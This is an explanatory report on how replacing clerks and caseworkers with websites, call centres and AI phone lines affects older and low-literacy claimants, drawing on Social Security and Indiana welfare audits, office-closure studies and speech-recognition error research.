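# When automated services replace human staff: what older and low-literacy people lose, and how AI agents could serve people who never use them

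## What do human staff do that a form or a machine does not, and who relies on it?

Pension offices, hospitals, councils and banks once dealt with the public almost entirely through clerks, caseworkers and people who answered the telephone. Since the 1960s machines have taken over a growing part of that work. Back-office computers came first, followed by telephone menus, kiosks, websites and apps. Organisations are now bringing in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for someone, such as booking an appointment or filing a claim. Clerks and machines are both intermediaries that turn a person's need into something an institution can act on. Older people have particular reason to care which of the two they deal with, as do people with low literacy, meaning those who read too poorly to manage the forms, menus and letters of everyday services. The groups only partly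 overlap, since many older people read well and many people with low literacy are young.

### A widow at the pension office

A widow in the United States might go to her local office of the Social Security Administration (SSA), the agency that pays public pensions, to report her husband's death. She brings a death certificate and explains when he stopped work, how long they were married and what she lives on now. The office can act only on dates, a relationship and a type of claim, so the clerk has to turn her account into those categories, which takes judgment. According to the agency's Office of Inspector General (SSA OIG), an application normally covers every benefit for which the claimant is eligible unless she limits it. A widow can sometimes gain by claiming only her widow's benefit and leaving her own retirement benefit to grow. Whether she should depends on her health, her savings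 and how soon she needs the money, which the death certificate doesn't show.

In the same conversation, the clerk can also see that the widow has written her own number where her husband's should go, and correct it before a wrong payment starts. If she missed a deadline because she was nursing him, the clerk may be able to accept the claim late, or may know who can. The clerk can also notice that she is agreeing to things she has not understood, or that she is in no state to decide anything that day. And when a dozen widows in a month have trouble with the same letter, the clerk can tell a manager that the letter is unclear.

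Staff often do these jobs badly. SSA employees must explain the advantages and disadvantages of filing so that the claimant can choose. In 2018 SSA OIG identified 13,564 people who had started a widow's or widower's benefit and a retirement benefit in the same month, before age 70. From a random sample of only 50, it estimated that 11,123 would have qualified for a higher monthly payment if they had delayed the retirement claim until 70, and that SSA had underpaid 9,224 of them by about $131.8 million, or about $14,000 each. CBS News reported on one widow in the audit who lost $13,000 because nobody had told her she could wait. SSA OIG's *SSA Needs to Take Steps to Ensure Widow(er)s Are Appropriately Paid* (2026) reports that some widows and widowers may still not be receiving their full benefit.

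The sums were larger in Britain. In its *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021), the National Audit Office estimated that 44,000 widows and widowers should have inherited more pension from a dead partner and were owed £568 million in total. Another 37,000 pensioners had missed an increase due on their 80th birthday. According to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, the rules were complex, the computers were old, and caseworkers often failed to set the manual reminders that later reviews depended on. The National Audit Office also found that the pensions department had no way to check whether many people were complaining about the same thing, so it could not tell unrelated errors from a fault in the system.

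A decent computer system would have caught nearly all the 80th birthdays, because the dates of birth were already on file. The American widow's case is different, because her choice depends on facts that only she has and on her learning that she has a choice.

### Officials who decide

The standard account of such staff is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He defines street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, or room to choose within the rules. They include teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, but also junior clerks in welfare and housing offices. Lipsky argues that their choices, added together, are the policy. A legislature may set the level of a benefit, but who gets it depends a good deal on the "crowded offices and daily encounters" in which staff hand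 it out.

Managers often try to remove discretion, but Lipsky gives three reasons why it persists. Some situations are too complicated for anyone to write the instructions in advance. Others call for observation and judgement about a particular person, because the public wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. Discretion also keeps up workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker. Adding rules does not reliably remove discretion, because a welfare rulebook can grow so long and contradictory that staff must choose which parts to enforce.

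In one of his examples, doctors made exceptions to a rule at hospitals run by the US Veterans Administration. The hospitals could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission, so doctors listed patients who needed treatment but not a bed as awaiting admission. Few of those patients were ever admitted. When the agency later allowed outpatient care, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme. The doctors had evidently been meeting a need that the rule did not allow for and that the official list hid, because it showed everyone on it as due for a bed.

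### From the counter to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers gradually changed this arrangement, most fully in the case of Dutch student grants. At first, officials made the decisions. They knew most of the applicants, telephoned some of them to ask how they were getting on, and estimated parents' income when the parents were shopkeepers with poor accounts. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters. But automating one step of a process means standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an official could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed.

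Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law formalised the arrangement, in which clerks typed in students' completed forms and the computer produced the decision. After a reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the typists began to disappear too. The result is a system-level bureaucracy, staffed by designers, managers, a help desk and a few lawyers. A person examines an individual case only if the citizen complains or objects.

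Automated services still require someone to match an applicant's circumstances to the institution's categories. Staff used to do this, but now applicants have to know which categories apply to them.

Human staff can make exceptions. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a public prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the automated system that followed, cameras recorded the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed that reduction. At first, the penalty notice did not include the collection agency's telephone number.

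Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who design the software. Someone must decide what a vague term in a statute means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student-grant system chose one reading of the rules for travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake affects every applicant rather than only the people one clerk serves.

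However, research by Groothuis and Svensson, which Bovens and Zouridis cite, found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that apply legal rules to the facts of a case) fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. If that holds generally, the half-automated office may be the worst of the three. Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether teaching or nursing could go the same way. Welfare offices, including Indiana's, later withdrew caseworkers too.

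Proposed remedies for rigid systems include customer panels and hardship clauses, which let citizens point to circumstances that the software leaves out. A hardship clause is worth having, but it helps only people who realise that something has gone wrong and can explain it, usually in writing.

### The case against the clerk

The Dutch officials who phoned students to ask how they were doing also awarded a girl less than a boy, because they reasoned that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw one student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. For students who lose out from this kind of discretion, a computer that ignores the car is an improvement.

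Favouritism can also defeat rules that legislators or courts would think important. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a plan to integrate its housing projects by race, under which staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many staff wanted to keep serving their traditional clientele, who were elderly, poor and white. According to Lipsky, they told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, processed everyone else routinely, and found the files they wanted while others stayed lost. Older people gained from this, so some of what they lose when staff no longer have discretion may be an advantage they held at someone else's expense.

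Prejudice persists. Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, emailed simple queries to more than 19,000 local public services in the United States, varying only the apparent race of the sender's name. Senders with white-sounding names got an answer 72% of the time. Those with black-sounding names were almost 4 percentage points less likely to get one, and their replies were less often cordial. The gap is modest for any one email, but people face it every time they need something.

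Some of this discrimination may be avoidable. Four randomised experiments by Andersen and Guul, in *Reducing Minority Discrimination at the Front Line*, support the idea that officials discriminate partly to cope with a heavy workload. If so, understaffing would cause some of the prejudice. Thomann, James and Deruelle (2025), in *Interventions to reduce bureaucratic discrimination*, reviewed 53 studies of attempts to reduce it and judged three types of intervention reliably effective, including outreach to clients.

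There are also plainer objections to relying on human staff. An official who can approve a payment can also sell the approval, or pay a claimant who does not exist. An office that depends on people has queues when they are busy and closes when they go home, while a website is open all night. Managers can also shorten office hours to reduce claims. Lipsky describes a strategy paper in which New York City officials, looking for ways to cut the welfare rolls, considered shorter hours for taking applications. They decided against drastic cuts partly for fear that welfare workers would go out and take applications in people's homes or on the street. Even at a well-run counter, a claimant who waits quietly may have her particular needs overlooked, but if she insists on her rights she may antagonise the person who decides, a risk she does not run with a website.

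### Who relies on staff most

Lipsky observes that poorer people are more exposed than others to what officials do because they cannot buy the same services privately. Reading ability matters too. The 2023 round of the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and regions. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that an average of 26% of adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy (17% at Level 1 and 9% below it), on a scale that goes up to Level 5. The share at or below Level 1 was 10% in Japan and 53% in Chile.

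People at Level 1 can find a piece of information on a single page of up to a few hundred words if the question points clearly to it and little else on the page distracts them. They can also pick out the relevant link on a website. They probably can't follow a letter that gives a rule on one page and the exception on the next. Most people below Level 1 can read a short, simple paragraph, so they are not illiterate in the ordinary sense. But the test material at that level contains no menus, links or tabs, and a website or kiosk usually begins with one of those.

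A broader count includes adults at or below Level 1 in either literacy or numeracy. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts that group at 31% of adults on average, 24% in England and 37% in the United States, and notes that they typically struggle to fill in basic forms or follow simple instructions. In the table below, the figures by age, from the OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?*, use this broader count. The figures by education, from the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, cover only literacy, so the two sets can't be compared.

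| Group | What the OECD counted | Share at or below Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–25 | Literacy or numeracy | 24% |
| Aged 55–65 | Literacy or numeracy | 43% |
| Aged 25–64, did not complete upper secondary school | Literacy alone | 61% |
| Aged 25–64, upper secondary school or further non-degree study | Literacy alone | 30% |
| Aged 25–64, degree or other tertiary qualification | Literacy alone | 13% |

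Literacy scores differ more by schooling than by age. On the 500-point scale, people aged 25 to 34 score on average 15 points above those aged 45 to 54, while within each of those age groups graduates score 73 to 75 points above people who left school early. The age gap also varies widely between countries. After the OECD adjusts for education and other differences, older adults in Sweden, New Zealand and the Slovak Republic are not measurably more likely than younger ones to have low skills, while in Chile, Estonia and Korea their chance of having low skills is more than 20 percentage points higher. A single round of testing cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of having gone to school in the 1960s.

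The OECD tested nobody over 65 in the survey, so it has no scores for most of the people who draw a pension. Literacy scores also don't measure internet use, and some older people in England never go online however well they read. A low score doesn't always mean poor schooling. In the 2023 round, a small group could not complete even the background questionnaire because of a language barrier, so the OECD estimated their scores from their circumstances. Of this group, 91% were born abroad and 31% had studied beyond secondary school, so they may read well in another language.

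These figures give a rough idea of how many people would find it hard to do the translating themselves that a clerk used to do for them, but none of them measures reliance on staff directly.

### Four kinds of non-user

A non-user is someone who is affected by a service or an AI agent but does not operate it. The term covers people in quite different positions. Suppose the pension office closes its counter and takes reports of a death only through a website. One widow tries the site but gives up when she reaches a page about limiting the scope of her claim. Another, who may be an excellent reader, avoids the site altogether, perhaps because she distrusts it or fears making a mistake with money.

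A widow leaves her benefits claim entirely to her nephew. He is a helper, someone who operates a digital service on another person's behalf. If he files the claim under her name, the office's records will show a successful online claim by a woman who has never used the site. They will not show whether he limited the claim to her widow's benefit, or knew that he could.

Other people never use the system but are still affected by it. A man who phones his doctor's surgery when the lines open at eight may find no appointments left, because other patients' AI agents booked them overnight. His problem is how the surgery shares out appointments between patients with and without agents. A clearer web page might help the widow who gave up, and a staffed phone line might reach the person who stayed away, but neither would get him an appointment.

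## What happened to claimants when welfare caseworkers and local offices were withdrawn?

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, announced that he would modernise the state's welfare system, which he called "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars" and poor service. That December the state awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process claims for food aid (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program), cash aid for poor families with children (Temporary Assistance for Needy Families) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state would still make the final decision on who qualified. Until then, a caseworker at the county office had met each family in person and guided it through its application. Now people would apply online or by telephone, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees would move to IBM's call centres.

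The contract's aims included central call centres, remote access, paperless files, lower costs and less fraud, according to the Indiana Supreme Court (2016), which later heard the dispute over it. Officials had come to see the personal tie between caseworker and claimant as a risk in itself. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, describe a caseworker who colluded with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food and cash aid. But they found that Indiana's error rates for food aid in 2007 were only slightly above the national average, and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

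IBM's system started in 12 fairly rural counties in October 2007, reached 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May. The state halted the expansion in January 2009, when 59 of its 92 counties had switched, and ended the contract that December. It then moved decisions back to local offices, where claimants were more likely to see a caseworker.

### How a missing payslip became a refusal

Previously, each caseworker was responsible for a set of families. IBM's staff instead took tasks from a computerised queue, so a claimant who rang twice spoke to two different people. No particular worker knew her case or had any reason to remember that she had promised to post a payslip on Friday.

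Claimants also had to resend documents that their county office already held on paper, because IBM wanted every record in electronic form. The ACLU, the civil liberties organisation whose Indiana branch won a case for the claimants, says that the state asked for as many as 20 to 30 documents and rejected the application if one was missing. Meanwhile, the staff who handled the documents were falling behind. According to Wu and Meyer, about 11,000 documents were waiting in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. Claimants who sent everything could therefore still have an incomplete file.

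A caseworker who noticed the gap could have rung and asked for the payslip. In the new system, staff often assumed the claimant had made the mistake and treated it as a refusal to cooperate, which was a ground for ending her benefits. They treated missed telephone appointments much the same way, although the call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. When Indiana later sued IBM, it cited a woman with terminal cancer who was in hospital on the day of her renewal interview. She rang the call centre to explain, but lost her benefits anyway. A deaf claimant waited much longer than she should have because IBM insisted on interviewing her by telephone.

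Some claimants were refused because call-centre workers had a backlog. Wu and Meyer report that these workers sometimes recommended refusing a claim early because it made their work look on time. The claimant could then reapply or appeal, but either might take months.

Claimants who were denied benefits had to work out what had gone wrong, because the denial letter did not explain it. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) lists six of the agency's codes, each with a stock phrase such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income". Beyond that, the letter gave only a general toll-free number. Even a good reader could not tell whether the agency wanted a payslip or a letter from an employer, or had lost both. Someone with low literacy may have had only the word "cooperate" to go on, which was misleading.

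The judges held that these letters breached the constitutional right to due process, meaning fair procedure before the state takes something away. They cited earlier rulings in which federal courts had observed that people tend to assume a government agency's calculations are correct, so mistakes go uncorrected unless the agency explains its decisions. But they ruled that the agency could keep refusing food aid for failure to cooperate. They also held that Sheila Perdue, a disabled claimant, was entitled to reasonable adjustments when she applied, though not necessarily to a caseworker.

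### Comparing the counties

Cases like these don't show how many people lost benefits, and a recession was pushing claims up across the country as IBM's system spread. Wu and Meyer used the unfinished roll-out to separate the system's effect from the recession's. They compared the change in enrolment in the 59 counties that had the system with the change over the same months in counties that kept their caseworkers. They left out the two most populous comparison counties, which were unlike the rest. If, for example, food-aid rolls grew by 10% where caseworkers stayed and shrank by 5% where they were withdrawn, the system's effect would be a fall of about 15%, three times the fall in the IBM counties alone.

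The method assumes that the two groups of counties would have followed similar trends without the switch. They had done so for the previous 18 years, through booms and recessions. After the switch, enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, did not diverge between the two groups. As a further check, Wu and Meyer compared Indiana with a weighted blend of other states and found a gap of about 10% in food-aid cases statewide, when just under half the caseload had moved to IBM. The table gives their main results.

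| Programme | How often recipients had to renew | Enrolment one year after the switch | Change in the share leaving each month | Enrolment four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid | Every 6 months | 24% lower | Up 1.05 percentage points | No difference |
| Food aid | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | Up 0.74 percentage points | 3% lower (not statistically significant) |
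| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% lower | Up 0.04 percentage points (not statistically significant) | 2% lower |

The programmes lost new entrants at fairly similar rates, but differed greatly in how many existing recipients they lost. This difference must lie mostly in the programmes, rather than in families on cash aid being needier and coping worse, because Wu and Meyer also found it among people who had been receiving all three benefits before the switch. Over three years, the number of these people on cash aid fell by 11.5% and the number on food aid by 4.2%, while the number on Medicaid hardly changed. Families on cash aid had to renew more often and report changes in income between renewals, which created more points at which they could lose the benefit. Medicaid recipients may also have been able to get help from hospitals and clinics, which have a financial interest in getting uninsured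 patients enrolled.

The drop in Medicaid enrolment was small but lasted longest, with enrolment still 2% lower four years after IBM's system ended. Few people had left the programme because of the system, so the shortfall was mainly people who never joined. The 2% figure is less certain than the others because the Medicaid results were no longer statistically significant once Wu and Meyer accounted for counties switching over in groups.

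The county comparison cannot separate the effects of Indiana's system being remote from the effects of its being badly run. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the state justified ending the contract largely by citing missed targets for abandoned calls and for processing claims on time. Justia's summary of the 2016 ruling in *State v. Int’l Bus. Machines Corp* says the court found that IBM's breaches together amounted to a material breach. A competent remote service would presumably have lost fewer people, but some of the damage came from the design. IBM planned to replace the named caseworker with a queue of tasks and to have claimants send their documents again.

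The system used web forms, scanned paper and call-centre staff, not anything like modern AI. Software that could answer every call at once might have cleared the backlog, but if it had followed the same rule about cooperation, it would still have refused people for a missing payslip, and done so more quickly.

The results also reflect younger families more than pensioners. Cash aid goes mainly to households without an elderly member, and people on the three programmes in Indiana were less likely to be elderly than recipients nationally.

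### When a Social Security office closed

The SSA, the pensions agency from the widow's case, also runs the two federal disability benefits, one for people with a work history and one for people with very little money. It closed 118 local offices in the years after 2000. Staff at these offices helped applicants fill in long forms about their treatment, past jobs and daily activities, and often collected their medical records. Examiners in separate state offices decided who was disabled enough to qualify, so a closure took away help with applying but did not change the test for qualifying.

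In *Who Is Screened Out*, Deshpande and Li (2019) measured the effects of office closures. The agency tended to close offices in places with smaller populations and fewer applications, so comparing those places with the rest of the country could have been misleading. They instead compared areas that had just lost their office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Nothing they could observe consistently predicted which areas would lose their office first.

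After the closures, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded a benefit fell by 16%, and both were still down two years later. Because awards fell by more than applications, the people who stopped applying must have been, on average, more likely to qualify than those who still applied. In an average postal district, a closure reduced applications by 3.3 and awards by 2.6 every quarter. On those figures, nearly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with little more than half of the applications made in the comparison areas.

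Another possible explanation is that some people applied without help, described their condition badly and were refused when they otherwise would not have been. Deshpande and Li doubt that this explains much, because state examiners send incomplete files back, but they can't rule it out. It would hardly justify the closures, since these applicants too would have received a benefit if their office had stayed open.

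Applications fell most, by 34%, among people whom examiners reject at first but the agency later approves on appeal. Their conditions are real but hard to prove, and good paperwork presumably matters most for them. Applications fell by only about 3% among people with the most severe and lasting conditions, and by about 5% among people who would never have qualified.

The fall in applications also varied with education, from 14% among people who had not finished high school to 7% among high-school graduates and 5% among college graduates. Applications fell less among people over 50 (5%) than among younger people (13%). This suggests that older people and people with little schooling should not be treated as one group, although the figures concern people claiming disability benefits and can't show how retired people fare when they lose an office.

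Online applications rose by about 14% after offices closed, but fewer than one in ten applications had been made online before. In an earlier version of the study, Deshpande and Li (2017) found that better-off applicants hurried to file before their office closed, and that some of them moved to the website afterwards. Poorer and less educated applicants did neither. The benefit for people with very little money had no online application until 2017, after the period of the study. Adult applications for it fell by 14%, twice as much as for the benefit that people could apply for online.

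### Why crowding mattered more than distance

The closures added about 10 minutes to the drive to the nearest office, or 37 minutes to the trip by public transport. To separate the effect of the longer journey from that of slower processing, Deshpande and Li compared closures that sent people to slow offices with those that sent them to quick ones, and closures that added a lot of travel with those that added little. Each extra day that an office took to process applications reduced the number of applications by 1.8%, while each extra kilometre of driving reduced it by only 0.1%.

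Given how much crowding and distance actually changed, crowding at the neighbouring office accounted for 54% of the fall in applications and distance for 4%. The remaining 42% came from other costs of changing offices, which might include finding out where the new office was or losing the old one's contacts with local doctors and schools. For the fall in awards, these other costs accounted for slightly more than crowding did, though the difference may be due to chance.

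Results from neighbouring areas also point to crowding. People there kept their own office and had no further to travel, but they now shared it with claimants from the area whose office had closed. Applications from these neighbouring areas fell by 4.6% and awards by 9.3%.

The average wait at the counter had grown by less than five minutes, which seems too little to make anyone give up a disability pension. Deshpande and Li treat the wait as a sign of more general crowding, including less time and worse help for each person. The crowding also affected callers, since most people dealt with their local office by telephone. The agency moved staff from the closed offices to nearby ones, where the number of staff per resident rose. But the newcomers may have needed time to learn a different mix of claims and to get to know the local doctors and schools.

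In Indiana, distance seems to have mattered more. The state rents its food-aid offices and often moves them when a lease runs out. *The Intersection of Place and Need* (Bitler, Cook and colleagues, 2025) uses moves between 2006 and 2016 to study the neighbourhoods that offices left. In towns and cities, the nearest office was typically three or four miles further away for the first year, and the number of food-aid cases fell by 7–9% over two years. The effects were much smaller in rural areas, where people are used to driving. Nearly every county kept an office throughout, so crowding is a less likely explanation. Perhaps some people had applied only because they walked past the office, and Deshpande and Li would count the loss of that reminder among the other costs of switching.

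### Does hassle keep out the right people?

Some economists would expect losses like these, and might even welcome a few of them. In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that hassle can improve a benefit system by screening applicants. An agency can't easily see who needs help, but it can make everybody queue. Someone who could be earning good money loses more by queuing for an afternoon than someone who can't find work, and so is the one who goes home. This wastes some of the applicants' time, but more of the money reaches people who need it.

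This works only if hassle burdens capable people more, which is plausible for a queue but much less so for a form. A poor reader may be unable to finish a long form that takes a good reader half an hour. Deshpande and Li show that the same economic model gives the opposite result when applying takes mental effort instead of time, because the people least able to work are then also the first to give up. Behavioural economists reach a similar conclusion, arguing that poverty takes up so much of people's attention that the neediest are especially likely to miss a deadline.

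*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) supports the idea of a screen. The experiment offered American households help with applying for food aid that they probably qualified for but did not receive. Deshpande and Li report that the help lowered the average benefit and raised the average health of the people who enrolled, which suggests that the paperwork had mostly been holding back the less needy. Even so, the screen was probably keeping out people whom the law meant to help, though with smaller sums.

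Wu and Meyer found the same pattern in Indiana, but only among first-time applicants. Using tax records from before IBM's system arrived, they found that new food-aid recipients in the IBM counties had incomes 8.9% lower than would otherwise have been expected, so better-off people had evidently dropped out. Indiana's overpayment rate also fell sharply compared with the national rate, and some of the people who dropped out had probably never qualified, so to that extent the governor got what he wanted.

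At renewal the pattern reversed. The people who left food aid had incomes 7.9% lower than expected, had slightly less schooling, were 5.1% more likely to be disabled and had been on the programme longer. Wu and Meyer suggest that hassle drives away both people who barely need the money and people who can't manage the paperwork. The first group are mostly new applicants. Many of them have left by renewal, and those still enrolled include more of the second group.

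That can't be the whole story, because the closure of Social Security offices also affected people applying for the first time, yet it made matters worse instead of better. The most likely reason is that a disability application requires medical evidence and a full work history, which is much closer to a test of skill than to waiting in a queue. So the effect of hassle probably depends on the kind of effort it demands as well as the stage at which it comes.

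Both the renewals in Indiana and the office closures disproportionately caused people with less schooling to lose benefits. Neither study tested reading, but schooling is a reasonable substitute because literacy scores varied strongly with it in the OECD's survey. The screening theory therefore offers little reassurance about people with low literacy.

Whether the closures were worthwhile overall depends partly on whom the benefits are for. Deshpande and Li compared the savings on administration and on payments to undeserving claimants with what deserving claimants lost. By the agency's own standard of disability, the costs to society outweighed the gains by 5.4 to 1, or $1.2 billion for all 118 closures. If only the most severely disabled count as deserving, the gains exceeded the costs. That position is coherent, but it supports a stricter test of disability, which a legislature could enact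 directly.

### Where online application helped

Remote application has also led more people to claim benefits. Foote, Grosz and Rennane found that applications and awards both increased after the SSA made a major improvement to its online form for disability and retirement benefits. Zuo and Powell found that access to broadband raised take-up of disability benefits. Hicks (2025) cites both results in *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-Up and Targeting*. But electronic filing does not always increase take-up. Deshpande and Li cite an earlier study that found a moderate increase for a tax credit for low earners, and another that found no effect for unemployment insurance.

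These findings are compatible with what happened in Indiana. A better online form gives people another way to apply, and those who can use it no longer need an appointment. If crowded offices deter the rest, they should benefit too, as long as the agency doesn't cut staff in response. Indiana replaced caseworkers with a website and telephone line, so people who could use neither were worse off.

Hicks studied a more gradual replacement in the Canadian province of British Columbia, which cut its welfare offices from 128 to 64 between 1999 and 2014 while it moved their work to call centres and a website. On average, a closure reduced the number of local people on ordinary welfare by 11.5%. The number on disability assistance fell by 1.6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero and far from the American result. Hicks also found little change in how needy the remaining recipients were. The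 losses were somewhat larger among younger and healthier adults and among people who had never claimed before. A website may be a poor substitute for an office for someone who doesn't know what to look for. Even applicants who did know had to take signed documents to a government office in person.

Two other findings suggest that such people want to deal with a person when they apply for benefits. In an experiment by Castell and colleagues, which Hicks also cites, assigning a social support worker to help with the application raised take-up of benefits by 31%. When Bitler and colleagues asked food-aid offices in Indiana and several other states how they received applications, the most common answer was in person. One office that had an online portal still reported receiving 80% of its applications in person.

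## How do automated phone lines lose callers, and why do their figures not show it?

Callers who got through to Indiana's welfare line spoke to a person, but on the SSA's national number an automated system now answers first and is meant to handle the call without staff. The telephone should suit people with low literacy, because it requires no reading, and older people who never go online. How well it serves them depends largely on what they have to do before they reach a person.

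### Finding the right words

Older automated lines read out a menu and wait for the caller to press a key or say a word. The US Postal Service has run one since 1996. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), callers choose between English and Spanish, answer a question about recent service alerts and then reach a main menu, which leads to further choices. Because callers can't look back at a spoken list, they have to hear every option and remember the most likely one in case nothing later fits better. A caller who is hard of hearing may miss an option and never know it was there.

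Since April 2025 the SSA's phone line has opened with the question "How can I help you today?" instead of a menu, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* by AARP, which lobbies for older Americans. Callers no longer have to remember a list of options, but they now have to come up with the right phrase themselves, when before they only had to recognise it.

For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 lawyers and benefits specialists who help people claim disability benefits. They held the interviews in mid-2025, and two disability-rights organisations hosted the report. One lawyer said that callers who "can't tell the AI the right words" don't get through to an employee. A paralegal had found her local office's old press-a-key menu annoying but quick, and the new assistant far worse. Within a few weeks, many of the interviewees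 had learned which word to repeat until a person came on the line, which is harder for someone who calls only once than for people who call several times a week.

Knowing the agency well doesn't always help callers. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the agency might later take back. In KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, he says that pressing keys did nothing and that the bot kept giving stock answers to questions he hadn't asked. It eventually malfunctioned and put him through to an employee.

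### How well machines hear older voices

The software also has to recognise what the caller said. Researchers measure this by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), older Dutch adults talked to a chatbot designed for elderly people. OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, Whisper, had an error rate of 12%, and Mistral's Voxtral had one of 17%. For Dutch adults reading aloud, the rates were 4% and 5%. Much of this gap probably comes from the difference between talking and reading aloud, since the same version of Whisper has had an error rate of 23% on recordings of English meetings.

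If errors fell at random, an eight-word request would be transcribed correctly about 36% of the time at an error rate of 12%, and 72% of the time at 4%. But many errors are harmless. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports error rates of 8.6% to 10.1% for three versions of Whisper on older people's unscripted speech. Nearly half of the errors were missing words, and these were disproportionately hesitations. A phone line can handle a request without the hesitations, but it needs the word that distinguishes a widow's benefit from a retirement benefit.

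Age alone is a poor predictor of who gets misheard. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared several speech recognition systems on the same recordings. The Whisper models had their highest error rate with speakers aged 46 to 65 (11.8% for the medium-sized model), while Alibaba's Qwen3 models had their lowest with that age group (2.8% for one model). *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) found that errors were generally most frequent for the youngest speakers in its recordings of African American English, but the age bands differed between places, so that result may not reflect age itself.

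Illness seems to matter more consistently. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that Whisper is less accurate for older adults with dementia, and that quieter and rougher voices lead to more errors. People with cognitive impairment also tend to speak more slowly and pause more often, so a phone system that treats a long pause as the end of a sentence may cut them off.

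These results concern age and illness, not literacy. None comes from the SSA's system, and the agency's auditors did not measure how often that system misheard callers.

### Scripted answers, queues and callbacks

The SSA's phone chatbot has answers to 74 common questions, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), a December 2025 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. AARP called the line about 25 times in late 2025. When its caller asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the agency's website. When the caller repeated the question, the bot recommended the website again at greater length, and near the end it said to say "agent" if applying online was impossible. Someone who avoids websites because she reads poorly would have had to catch that word. On other calls, the bot mixed up retirement benefits with the benefit for people with very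 little money.

AARP acknowledges that its test was unscientific, and it has an interest in the result. A lawyer in Philadelphia told AARP that the bot sometimes cut off her clients because it treated their questions as answered, though she also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. Many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems, and she thinks they need a trained person to help them explain what they want.

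A caller who asks for an employee joins a queue, and if the estimated wait is over five minutes, the system offers to ring her back. Holding uses up minutes on a prepaid phone. For a callback, she needs a phone she can keep with her and hear ringing, perhaps for two hours, and she must then explain her problem from the beginning. The system calls her three times. If staff haven't rung by the end of the day, the agency cancels the request.

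Savin and colleagues' interviewees welcomed some features of automated phone lines. One lawyer was pleased to get callbacks within office hours and to hear an estimated wait, after years of holding without knowing whether anyone would answer. But some of the interviewees' clients had to borrow a phone, which made it hard for them to wait for a callback.

Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, told AARP that she never got her callback from the SSA. She had closed her old bank account and needed to give the agency her new details, and her payments had stopped in the meantime. The website did not recognise her middle initial and locked her out. The nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's staff eventually fixed the problem.

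### What the Social Security auditors found

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, requested the audit in July 2025, after her staff had called the SSA more than 50 times in June. Her office reported that over half the calls never reached a person and that the rest took 102 minutes on average. The agency's published average for June was 13 minutes. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* gives the inspector general's figure for people who stayed on hold that month as 64.5 minutes. Warren's small test therefore overstated the typical hold, but by much less than the published average understated it.

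The audit covered the 2025 fiscal year, from October 2024 to September 2025, when the agency received about 94 million calls on the national number. The table shows what happened to those calls, with figures rounded to the nearest million.

| How the call ended | Calls | Share | Part of the published wait average? | Post-call survey offered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% | No | No |
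| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% | Yes, with most callbacks at zero minutes | Yes |
| The caller or the agency abandoned it | 23 million | 25% | No | No |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% | No | No |

The published average, called the average speed of answer, measures how long callers "actively" wait on hold before speaking to an employee. For the whole year it was about 15 minutes. But the 9.3 million callers who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov. Another 23.8 million took a callback, which came after 109 minutes on average. The agency recorded a wait of zero for those who accepted the first callback offer.

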